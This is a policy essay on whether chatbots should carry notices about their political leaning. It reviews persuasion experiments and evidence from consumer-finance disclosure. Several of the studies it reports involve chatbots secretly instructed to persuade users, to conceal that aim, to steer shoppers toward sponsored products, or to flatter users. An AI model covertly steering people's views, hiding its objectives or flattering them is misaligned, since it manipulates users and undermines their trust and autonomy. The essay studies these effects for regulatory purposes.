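A chatbot could offer a similar choice the first time someone asks about a contested policy, between "Give me the main arguments on each side" and "Tell me which side you think is stronger". The provider could apply the choice through the system prompt. In Neumann and colleagues' survey, 79% of participants wanted some influence over the system prompt, which suggests that some people would welcome this. More participants wanted to set preferences or pick from ready-made options than to edit the prompt without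 restrictions, which only 8% wanted.

Unlike a notice, such a choice would change the answer even for users who knew nothing about political bias. But it would not tell them which way the model leans, and a model can still favor one side in an answer that covers both. Users might also pick whatever option the provider put first or made most attractive. If the options were "progressive" and "conservative", many people would presumably choose their own side.

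### Notices that people see every day

The FTC's proposal makes the problem of repetition worse. To comply, a company that steers its model would need what Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation call a "prominent and persistent disclaimer". Users would have many chances to read it, but they would also learn that it never contains anything new.

Ben-Shahar told Congress that consumers have become "numb" to disclosures and that ignoring them is rational because nobody has time to read them all. He said that reading a year's privacy notices would take 76 days of full-time work, at a cost of $781 billion. The dollar figure matches McDonald and Cranor's, but their estimate of 244 hours comes to about 30 eight-hour days, which supports his point nearly as well. Lack of time explains why people skip long documents, but not why they would stop noticing a ten-word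 sentence. His testimony includes no data on how quickly people stop paying attention to a short notice.

Many chatbots already display a permanent reminder that they can make mistakes. According to the FTC's figure, people accept more than 90% of answers without further checking, which suggests that such warnings have little effect. The figure can't show whether people have stopped noticing the reminder or have read it and decided that checking isn't worth the trouble.

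Providers could slow the rate at which users learn to ignore the notice by showing it less often, for example only when a user asks about politics. It would then appear in about one US conversation in 17 by Anthropic's broad count, or about one in 200 by the narrower count. The Behavioural Insights Team found modest support for this kind of timing. When a pet insurance website explained how it would use each piece of information as the customer typed it in, understanding of the privacy policy rose by 9%. The provider would have to recognise political questions reliably, and would probably miss some that matter, such as a request to proofread a tenant's letter to the council.

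*The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a stricter filter, under which companies would find out what customers believe about a contract and put only terms that were both unfavourable and unexpected in a warning box. A chatbot would then carry no notice on topics where users already expect the slant that tests find. If users expected left-leaning answers on abortion and got them, but expected neutral answers on school vouchers and mostly got conservative ones, the warning would appear only for vouchers. This would save users' attention for notices they can learn from. But users may still overlook the box. Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested whether simpler formats, including boxes like this, would get people's attention, and the boxes didn't.

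### What people say they want

Demand for disclosure appears high in surveys. In Neumann and colleagues' survey of 109 people, most of them frequent AI users, 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts (68% definitely wanted it, and 21% said it depended on the situation). Asked when they would like to see the information, 60% chose their first use of a chatbot, 55% chose system updates, and 55% chose the settings page. One participant would be "very curious to know if ideological shaping was occurring" in answers on subjects such as politics.

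Participants gave these answers after the researchers had explained system prompts to them and shown them examples. Ticking a box in favour of transparency takes little effort, while reading a prompt takes eight minutes. Even stated demand shrinks when the question is more specific. The most popular format, the complete system prompt, drew 27% of the choices, and a summary drew 23%.

People also seem to want disclosure of almost anything. In Bambauer's experiment (*Are Privacy Policies Informational or Ideological?*, 2017), participants favoured mandatory disclosure of every product feature she asked about, including mercury in vaccines and genetically modified food. If people favour disclosing everything, high support for AI disclosure is weak evidence that AI notices deserve priority over others.

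People's reports of their own reading are no more reliable. In one survey that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies, yet more than three-quarters of the same age group skipped NameDrop's. Researchers call this gap the privacy paradox. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, disputes the label and attributes the gap to uncertainty in the situation rather than inconsistency in people, since the risks of sharing data often become clear only later. Similarly, chatbot users may sincerely want to know about political slant but skip the notice because they can't tell in advance which answers the slant will affect. A survey figure of 89% is therefore poor evidence of how many users would notice a disclosure, though it is good evidence that a mandate would be popular.

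### Judging companies by what users understand

A regulator could measure what users know instead of prescribing notices. Lauren Willis, a law professor at Loyola Law School, argues for this in *Performance-Based Consumer Law*. She compares it to pollution control, where governments cap emissions instead of telling factories how to build their chimneys. *Is time up for mandated disclosure?*, published by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, describes a similar "customer confusion cap", a limit on how many customers may misunderstand a product. One reason for a cap is that a company that profits from confusion can print the required words and design everything around them so that nobody takes them in. Under a cap, its designers and data analysts would have to make the facts clear.

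The review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, distinguishes two standards in Willis's proposal. A comprehension standard asks whether customers understand the terms, and a suitability standard asks whether they end up with a service that suits them. A suitability standard makes sense for a loan that a borrower can't afford, but much less for political leaning, because officials would have to decide which chatbot suits which voter.

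Under a comprehension standard, a regulator could choose a fact that users should know, such as the direction in which an assistant's housing answers leaned in a published test. An auditor would then ask a random sample of people who had used the assistant for a month whether those answers leaned left, right or neither way. The company would pass if enough of them knew. A third of people who knew nothing would guess correctly by chance, so if 50% answer correctly, the share who know is about (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 25%. Without this correction, a 50% pass mark would let a company pass even if three-quarters of its users didn't know which way the answers leaned.

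The company could meet the target however it liked, whether with a notice, a short tutorial, a choice screen or a change to the product itself. If most users assume that the assistant is neutral, making its answers more balanced would make that belief true, and the company would meet the target without displaying anything. This would be the best outcome for people who care more about slanted answers than about notices.

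The approach goes further than the FTC's standard for a disclaimer, which also depends on what users understand but applies only to companies that steer their models. Willis has worked on how to enforce the approach. Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud* describes court orders that would require a company caught deceiving its customers to reduce confusion to a set level by a deadline and pay for independent audits to prove that it had. King (2023), in *White paper*, describes a 2018 report that she, Willis and Manoj Hastak wrote to help Australia's securities regulator judge whether auditing and capping confusion was feasible.

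The standard is harder to apply to political leanings, because an auditor needs a correct answer to mark users' answers against, and different tests of a model's leanings can give different results. A regulator that chose the test would be officially deciding a product's politics, which would raise the same constitutional objection as a compulsory "leans left" label. The standard would be easier to defend for plainer facts, such as whether the provider gave the model instructions about political topics, or whether the model's answers change with the information it has about the user.

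### How to find out

The question needs records from real chatbot users who see real notices while doing something else. A provider could assign accounts at random to one of five versions:

- no notice;
- a link to a document about the model's political tests;
- a one-line directional notice beside every political answer;
- the same notice beside the first political answer only;
- a choice between arguments from both sides and the assistant's own verdict.

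The provider would count how many people opened the link, chose each option or asked for the other side's case. Clicks can't show whether anyone read a one-line notice, so a day or so later researchers would also have to ask a random sample of users whether they had seen a notice and what it said. They should ask the group without a notice the same questions, because some people in it will say that the chatbot leans left only because they already believed it. The difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of the notice.

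Researchers should run the trial for several months and put the questions to a new sample of users each month. If 40% could name the direction after the first week and 35% still could after three months, Ben-Shahar's claim about numbness would be wrong for this kind of notice. If the figure fell to 5%, users would have learned to ignore the permanent notice, and showing it once might work just as well. Researchers would need to analyze people who joined during the trial separately, because a steady average could hide a decline among long-standing users.

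A large provider easily handles enough conversations for such an experiment. Even if only half a percent are political, two million conversations would yield 10,000 political ones. Getting access to them is harder, because the provider owns the records and may not want to tell millions of customers about its model's slant for the sake of an experiment. A legislature could address this by requiring such a trial in a few states before making any notice compulsory nationwide.

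## What people do when told that a chatbot is slanted

In the experiment that came closest to testing a notice about which way a chatbot leans, people told that the chatbot was biased against their party still changed their minds after talking to it, but by about a quarter less than people who weren't told. The conditions made an effect more likely, because participants couldn't skip the notice and the chatbot was trying hard to persuade them. Researchers don't seem to have tested the label that a mandate would probably produce, which would show the same message to users who dislike the model's leaning and users who share it.

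### How far chatbots move opinions

A notice can reduce a slanted chatbot's influence only if the chatbot changes people's minds. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it liberal for some participants, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.

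The versions used similar persuasive techniques, but the conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised a more equitable society. As with the two rent-control answers, this kind of emphasis can sway a reader without any false statements.

Those chatbots had instructions to be partisan. Aldahoul and colleagues also tested models without such instructions, in an experiment where 1,523 Americans held three-minute conversations about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers picked the models whose earlier answers leaned furthest left or right. When they told a model to argue its side, opinions moved about 10.6 percentage points further towards that side than when they let it talk naturally. The models that talked naturally had no detectable effect, though the margin of error allows for a shift of about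 two points on a question that otherwise splits evenly.

This result weakens the case for leaning notices, because most of the leaning they would describe is unintentional. But the exposure lasted only three minutes, and small effects could add up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested longer exposure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters, who spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot and then used it for another eight. During those eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

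The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average). A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by about 21.

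A lack of opportunities to persuade explains only part of the gap. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added economics news and suggested topics to the home screen. But even among people who received at least one argument for the assigned side, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This may be because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained conversation. The third of users whose habits gave the chatbot the most opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but the researchers found no sign that their opinions changed more.

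Deliberate steering therefore seems a larger risk than a leaning a model picked up by accident, at least when the steering is open and sustained. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reached the compatible conclusion that much of a model's persuasive power comes from post-training and prompting, both of which a company controls. Their experiments involved 76,977 people and 19 models.

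### A warning that the chatbot favours the other party

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested what happens when users expect a political slant. They asked Americans about six claims that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Then 2,144 people who believed at least one claim discussed it with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

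Just before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- a waiting screen with no information about bias;
- a generic notice that companies try to make these models balanced but that no system is perfectly neutral;
- a directional notice that the training data contained a lot of material from the other party's side, which might bias the model against the reader's own side;
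- a stronger directional notice that added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party.

| Screen | Average fall in belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Cut in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | – |
| Generic notice | about 1.17 | about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Directional notice | 0.93 | 23% (margin of error 9% to 35%) |
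| Directional notice with Altman material | 0.86 | 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%) |

The generic notice's effect was 0.017 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.058. The experiment could still have missed a modest effect, since the data are compatible with a cut of up to about 17%.

The directional notices left most of the chatbot's influence intact. Among people who had firmly believed a claim, 34.4% gave it up entirely when they saw no notice, and 22.1% did so after the notice with the Altman material. People who saw that notice also wrote more and argued back more during the conversation, and they trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards. DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that these people lost interest or dismissed the chatbot.

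This result is hard to call a success for disclosure, because the model's arguments supported the economists' consensus and the notices made people less likely to give up misconceptions. Some people who would otherwise have changed their minds about rent control presumably kept a belief that the evidence doesn't support. Readers can't tell from a notice about a model's general leaning whether a particular answer is slanted.

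Readers don't seem to have used the stated direction of the slant to judge ChatGPT's arguments either. If they had, a Republican who supports rent control should have found ChatGPT's case against it more convincing after reading that ChatGPT leans left. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the notices reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception ChatGPT was challenging fitted the person's party. These comparisons involve smaller groups and are less certain than the main result. They suggest that people took the notice as a reason to resist the chatbot in general, which is a cruder response than advocates of disclosure hope for.

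A notice about a chatbot's slant can work even if it is wrong. Republicans read that the model's training data tilted left, while Democrats read that the same model's training data tilted right. Most tests place ChatGPT on the left, yet the notices worked on Democrats too. The estimated effect was somewhat larger for them than for Republicans, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers told participants afterwards that the evidence on the direction of the bias was inconclusive. A company required to publish a label based on a poor test would have no such chance to correct it, and users' reactions would not show that the label was wrong.

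The notice in the experiment also had advantages that a real one would lack. Everyone saw it immediately before a political conversation, and between 76% and 80% later remembered correctly which bias, if any, it had mentioned. The directional text ran to roughly 90 words, far longer than a line beside an answer. Each person who read it also learned that the model leaned against their own views, whereas a public "leans left" label would be unwelcome to only some readers.

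### Why one general warning worked and another didn't

DiGiuseppe and Robison's generic notice failed, but a differently worded one worked well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, GPT-4.1 tried to change people's views on building denser housing. Participants then answered questions about housing policy and chose whether $100 should go to a charity that works against gentrification or one that promotes mixed-use housing and zoning reform. In the second, xAI's Grok 4.5 argued with each person about one of 15 subjects, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty.

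Some participants first read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, may emphasise one side of an issue and can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate. This warning didn't say which side the model would favour, but it reduced opinion change by an estimated 46%. In the second experiment, another group was also told which answer the model had been instructed to argue for. This made no detectable difference, as the general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and the more specific one reduced it by 3.5.

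Both estimates from the second experiment have margins of error that run from about zero to almost seven points, so the experiment could have missed a large effect of naming the direction. The 46% may also be too high because it averages percentage cuts across experiments and topics. The two warnings together reduced opinion change by 2.06 points, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.42 points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a cut of about a quarter, close to DiGiuseppe and Robison's 23%, but this is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently.

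Wording probably explains much of the difference in the two generic notices' effects. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice was mostly reassuring and could easily leave a reader more relaxed. It described diverse training data and companies' efforts to reduce bias, then advised readers to treat answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Orchinik and Rand warned that someone might be using the model to manipulate the reader.

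An experiment with 1,500 British adults supports this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had a chatbot argue for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would promote and the order to conceal that aim.

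Of the people who saw the plain AI label, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it because almost everyone in every group knew that they were talking to an AI. This is a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to make sure users know when they are dealing with an AI system. People who saw the instructions learned something about the conversation that they couldn't otherwise have known. They argued back more than people who saw no disclosure and, when given the choice, wrote slightly more messages.

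The warnings about motives were true in both experiments because the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade. The same wording would mislead users of an ordinary assistant whose leaning came from web pages and raters' preferences. An honest notice for that assistant would have to omit the claim of manipulation, which may be what makes the warnings effective.

Strong wording is appropriate for the FTC's main target, a company that secretly trains its model to serve some other goal. The agency's sample disclaimer doesn't specify a political direction, but Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that disclosing other objectives could still make people more resistant. Publishing a system prompt could have the same effect if it contained a political instruction and users saw it before the conversation.

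### Noticing a slant without resisting it

People can recognise that a chatbot is slanted, or distrust the company behind it, and still adopt its view. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the people who talked to a partisan chatbot realised that it was biased, and the researchers found no significant evidence that it influenced them less than those who didn't. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and the people who noticed may have differed in other ways, such as having had the most blatantly slanted conversations. People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed to be influenced slightly less, but that result has the same weaknesses.

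In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced the same OpenAI model to 403 Americans either as "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or as "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. The model then argued against each person's view, either on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Participants who were told the model was Chinese had less faith in its good intentions beforehand, but they moved towards its position about as much as those who were told it was American. Only ten of the participants' 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin.

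This doesn't necessarily conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's findings. Liu and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than about 0.28 standard deviations, so their smaller experiment could have missed effects like the 0.18 and 0.22 that the directional notices produced. The messages also differed. Liu and colleagues' participants read that the model was an impressive product of Chinese innovation, with no suggestion that it would slant its answers. A user who reads only that a chatbot comes from a company with partisan owners might react much as they did.

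Even an explicit warning can fail to make people recognise bias. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes chatbots that steered shoppers towards sponsored products. It reports an average score of about 35% for detecting this bias among people who had read a warning and saw prominent "Sponsored" labels throughout. The score was about 18% without the warning and labels, and 9.5% when the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing. Perhaps shoppers noticed which products were sponsored but didn't connect this with the chatbot's advice. Users could similarly remember a "leans left" label and still not recognise the slant when an answer about rent control leaves out the landlords' case.

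### Users who share the leaning

Many users would read in a notice that the chatbot favours the side they already support. They might ignore the notice, or it might lead them to trust the chatbot more. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test this, since nobody in their experiment read that the model favoured their own party.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from tests of warnings about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The more detailed warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but no warning made them less likely to be swayed by its advice. The paper's proposed explanations include the pleasure of feeling understood and the common belief that bias affects other people more than oneself. A chatbot that shares someone's politics will often agree with them too, so a notice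 about its leaning could also fail to reduce its influence. The comparison is loose because personal advice differs from political argument.

The British experiment is more encouraging, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of disclosing the chatbot's instructions depended on whether people already supported the policy. People may dislike covert persuasion even when they agree with its aim, but they have less to object to when nobody intended the chatbot's leaning.

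A fairly simple experiment could show how people react when told that a chatbot leans their way. Researchers would randomly assign Democrats and Republicans to see "leans left", "leans right" or no label. The chatbot would then argue for a left-wing answer with half of each group and a right-wing answer with the other half. If Democrats who read "leans left" moved further toward the chatbot's answer than Democrats who saw no label, the label would be working partly as an endorsement. The experiment would also show whether people discount only the arguments that fit the stated leaning. Three label conditions, two parties and two kinds of argument make 12 groups, so matching the roughly 530 people per group in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment would take about 6,400 participants.

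### Whether people stop using the chatbot

Advocates of disclosure expect some users to switch to another model. The experiments provide little evidence on that, because participants had no rival chatbot to switch to. The best evidence on quitting comes from Velez and colleagues, whose participants weren't told about the secret campaign but could notice it themselves. Those participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than people with the unmodified version did. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, in each case by about 0.14 points or less on a five-point scale.

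Their behaviour didn't change detectably. They sent about as many messages as the comparison group during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week. Without that payment, some might have stopped using the chatbot. A company would care about losing even a few customers, so the risk that users notice a slant may discourage companies from steering their chatbots politically, whether or not the law requires a label.

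Directional notices might especially discourage people from using chatbots to challenge their own opinions, which is a valuable use. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who read the version with the Altman material were less willing to use ChatGPT again for this purpose, by 0.20 standard deviations. Their general trust in chatbots fell by half as much. If this carried over to everyday use, a notice meant to protect people from one-sided answers could lead them to hear fewer opposing arguments. They might still ask the chatbot for recipes and help with emails but avoid it for political questions.

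Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust after their warning, so a notice can weaken a chatbot's influence without putting people off AI altogether. In the British experiment, people who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A company that had to disclose deliberate steering could expect similar anger from its critics, which would give it another reason to stop.

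### What a notice would do to persuasion overall

Based on DiGiuseppe and Robison's 23%, a rough estimate is that a public label would reduce persuasion by an average of 11.5% (0.5 × 23%). This assumes that the label appears before every political conversation, that half of users support the party it names as disfavoured, that everyone else ignores it, and that the chatbot would otherwise persuade both halves equally. Half is reasonable for the United States if self-described independents count towards the party they feel closer to, as they did in the experiment.

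The 23% is an average that already includes people who misread or forgot the notice, so the estimate shouldn't subtract them again, but it does need to subtract people who never look at the notice. The table shows the estimate under different assumptions about how many people never look and how users who share the model's leaning react.

| Assumption | Calculation | Cut in average persuasion |
|---|---|---|
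| Everyone sees the notice, and supporters of the leaning ignore it | 0.5 × 23% | 11.5% |
| Everyone sees it, and it makes supporters 10% easier to persuade | (0.5 × 23%) − (0.5 × 10%) | 6.5% |
| 40% of users look at it, and supporters ignore it | 0.4 × 0.5 × 23% | 4.6% |
| The same information is in a document that 1% of users read | 0.01 × 0.5 × 23% | about 0.1% |

The 40% is only an illustration, and 1% is high compared with how rarely people open software licences. The figure in the first row may also be too high. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people's views changed less when a model argued against their own party, even without a notice. They had predicted no such difference and want other researchers to confirm it. If those users account for only a third of a chatbot's total influence, a 23% cut in its influence on them reduces the total by about 8%.

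A notice can also increase disagreement between groups without changing a chatbot's average effect. For example, a chatbot might move everyone 10 points to the left without a notice. If a notice makes conservatives 23% harder to persuade and liberals 23% easier, conservatives move 7.7 points and liberals 12.3. The two groups end up 4.6 points further apart than they would have without the notice, but the average shift is still 10 points, so a regulator who looked only at the average would conclude that the notice had done nothing.

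The benefit of a notice also depends on how much the model influences users. If an ordinary model shifts opinion by two percentage points, about the largest shift consistent with Aldahoul and colleagues' results, an 11.5% cut prevents about a quarter of a point. For the secret campaign on basic income, which had an estimated shift of one point, the notice would prevent about a tenth of a point. For an openly persuasive conversation that shifts opinion by 21 points, it would prevent about 2.4. Most everyday users would therefore gain very little, unless small influences build up over years, which an eight-week experiment can't detect.

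Disclosure could prevent more corrections when a user has a fact wrong and the chatbot makes a real effort to explain why. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the notice with the Altman material reduced the share of firm believers who gave up a misconception from about 34% to 22%. If only half of users react to a public version of that notice, about 6 more in every 100 would keep a misconception that the conversation would otherwise have corrected.

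## Does disclosure change what people choose? Evidence from consumer finance

Disclosures about loans and credit cards usually have small effects on what customers do, while direct limits on lenders have had much larger ones. Disclosure had its largest effect in payday lending, where borrowing fell by about a tenth after customers saw what their fees added up to. These studies fill a gap left by the chatbot experiments, because most followed people using real products, often for months and through the lenders' own records. They are harder to apply to politics because a political leaning, unlike a loan, has no price or deadline. Almost everyone would rather pay less for a loan, but some users will want a chatbot that leans their way.

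### A disclosure and fee limits in the same law

The US Credit CARD Act of 2009 imposed a new disclosure and new limits on fees within a few months of each other. From February 2010, monthly credit card statements had to show how long it would take to clear the balance with minimum payments alone, what that would cost, and the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months. The law also barred banks from charging fees for exceeding a credit limit unless customers had agreed to them in advance, and it capped most late fees at $25.

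*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) measured both effects using records of 160 million accounts at the largest US banks. The researchers estimated what would have happened without the law by using small business cards as a comparison, since the law didn't cover them and their fees had been moving in step with those on consumer cards.

The fee limits saved customers 1.6% of what they borrowed each year, or $11.9 billion nationally. The disclosure raised the share of account holders paying at roughly the 36-month rate from 5.3% to 5.7%. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this saved at most $57 million a year, even if everyone who changed would otherwise have paid nothing, so the fee limits saved at least 200 times as much.

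The comparison is a little unfair to disclosure, because many customers probably never saw it. It appeared on monthly statements, which people who bank online rarely open. But even if ten times as many people had responded to it, the fee limits would still have saved customers about 20 times as much as disclosure.

Some of the people who moved to the 36-month payment may also have been paying more before and taken the figure as a recommendation. A political notice that suggests an action could have the same side effect. For example, a reader who would have looked up several articles on rent control might instead ask the chatbot for the landlords' case.

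In Pew's survey, 8% of US adults use chatbots for election information. If a notice changed the behaviour of 0.4% of them, that would be about one US adult in 3,000.

The fee limits worked mainly because customers didn't have to do anything. Among people with low credit scores, who gained the most, over-limit fees accounted for more than half of the saving. These fees fell almost to zero once banks needed consent to charge them, and banks still approved many of the purchases without charging the fee. The researchers found no sign that banks raised interest rates to make up the lost fees, as critics had predicted they would, but could rule out only that higher rates had offset more than 61% of the loss.

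The card study is good evidence that defaults can do more than notices. A chatbot could have a similar default, such as giving both sides of a contested policy unless the user asks for a verdict. A legislature can cap late fees, but it can't easily dictate how a chatbot answers a question about rent control, because that would raise stronger First Amendment objections than requiring a disclosure would. A company could still adopt the default voluntarily, or a government buyer could ask for it.

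### A notice in its own envelope

A disclosure can fail even when it is hard to overlook. For *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017) worked with a large Mexican bank and a sample of 167,190 credit cards whose holders seemed likely to fall behind on payments. The bank sent randomly chosen customers one of seven messages, alone in an envelope that looked like a monthly statement.

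One message told customers their own interest rate. The average rate was 44% a year, and only 3% of the customers surveyed claimed to know theirs exactly, so the message should have told most of them something new. It didn't change how much they owed or whether they paid on time, closed the account or opened a card at another bank. The sample was large enough that a meaningful effect would probably have shown up.

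Messages that compared customers with similar people had slightly larger effects. Telling customers they were high-risk reduced late payment by 8.2% of its average level, while telling them they were low-risk increased it by 7.6%. Warning customers not to be overconfident about repayment reduced their debt by about 0.7%. Any effects lasted only a month or two.

The low-risk message seems to have made people less careful, and designers of political labels risk the same result. A reader who would otherwise have checked a chatbot's answer might not if the chatbot is labelled "balanced", even though that label could be accurate on average but wrong about housing.

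### Envelopes that added up the fees

A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that the borrower repays on the next payday, often by taking out another one. Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested messages on the envelopes in which 77 American shops handed over the cash. The 1,441 borrowers who took part got either the usual envelope or one of three others:

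- a dollar comparison, which showed that borrowing $300 costs $45 in fees for two weeks and $270 for three months, against $2.50 and $15 on a credit card;
- an interest-rate comparison, which put the loan's annual rate of 443% beside 16% for a credit card and 18% for a car loan;
- a picture of how many times people typically renew a payday loan before paying it off.

Over about the next four months, people with the usual envelope borrowed in about 54% of pay periods. The dollar comparison cut this by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. It also reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, compared with $38 for the interest-rate comparison and $28 for the picture. Some borrowers also received a savings planner with a fridge magnet, but it had no effect.

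The dollar comparison probably worked because it corrected borrowers who counted the fee only once. They knew the $45 fee for a single loan, since the shops already displayed it. But when Bertrand and Morse asked by phone what three months of borrowing would cost, most of those who gave a figure named the fee for one pay period. The message showed the total beside a familiar alternative. But each of the three messages combined several ideas, so the experiment can't show which idea mattered most, and the differences between the messages' effects could be due to chance.

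Timing may have helped too. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the blog Credit Slips, points out that people at the counter have already decided to borrow and are unlikely to reconsider. But the envelope could influence their next loan, and borrowers were likely to keep it because it had the due date on it. A notice beside a chatbot's answer also arrives after the user has asked the question, so it may have more effect on the next question than on the current one.

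A chatbot could provide a similar total in a monthly summary: "You asked 40 questions about housing. In 25 answers, tenants' arguments got more space than landlords'." This would reveal a pattern that no single answer shows. But the provider would have to analyse its customers' political conversations, which many would dislike, and it would need a reliable way to score each answer. The number is also harder to use than the $270 figure, because people know that a smaller dollar amount would be better but may be quite happy with 25 out of 40.

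From January 2012, Texas required payday lenders to give borrowers a form with all three messages before every loan. Lending fell by 13% and stayed down for at least six months, and lenders didn't raise their prices (Wang and Burke, 2021, *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*). The experiment's result therefore held under a mandate, even though lenders had good reason to undermine it. This is probably the best evidence in finance for the advocates of disclosure.

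Austin and Dallas went further, limiting each loan to 20% of the borrower's gross monthly income and requiring borrowers to pay off a quarter of the original loan at each renewal. Lending fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas, three to five times as much as under the disclosure. The limits had no effect until the cities began to enforce them a few months later.

A larger fall in borrowing isn't necessarily better, because some people need the loan for an urgent car repair, and Wang and Burke cite studies that find payday loans helpful, harmful or neither. A disclosure lets borrowers judge for themselves whether a loan is worth taking. The same argument is stronger for political leaning, because there is no agreed amount that a regulator should try to remove.

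### Mortgage forms that people understood

A well-designed form can help most people learn more, but learning more doesn't show that they will choose differently. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) gave 819 recent borrowers the paperwork for two invented loans. Half got the forms then in use, and half got a redesigned form that put the main costs on its first page in plain language. Borrowers with the old forms answered 61% of the questions about the loans correctly, compared with 80% for those with the new one.

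Borrowers most need to know which loan is cheaper, but 24% of people still couldn't tell with the new form, down from 37% with the old ones. With either version, 30% missed a large final payment. These results are probably close to the best that could happen, because people were taking a test with the form in front of them and no home at risk.

An earlier study by the same two FTC economists is more worrying for political labels, because it tested a disclosure about the seller's motives. HUD had proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them for arranging loans at above-standard interest rates. Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the idea on more than 500 recent borrowers. The disclosure was likely to confuse people and led a significant share of them to choose a more expensive loan when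 a cheaper one was available. It also made them less likely to choose a broker's loan, even when it cost the same as a direct lender's or less.

The information about the broker's payment was true and relevant, but the total cost of the loan mattered more to the borrower. A leaning label could similarly distract users from a chatbot's accuracy. A user might reject a chatbot labelled "leans left" for an unlabelled one that has never been tested for political leaning, even though the labelled one gives more accurate answers about rent control. A mandate that covered only the largest developers would make this mistake easier. Adding an accuracy score to the label might help, but users would then have to weigh two scores.

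### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

A slanted chatbot resembles an adviser with a conflict of interest, such as a financial adviser who earns commission on the funds they recommend. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosure.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can leave clients worse off. Clients generally don't discount the advice enough, even when they know about the conflict, and disclosure can make the advice more biased. Advisers may feel morally free to exaggerate once they have warned the client, or they may exaggerate on purpose because they expect the client to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both explanations.

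An invented example shows how the two problems combine. A client has to guess the value of a jar of coins worth $20, and the adviser earns more if the guess is high. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the client accepts it. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $29. The client takes off $3 to allow for the conflict and guesses $26, which is $6 too high instead of $4.

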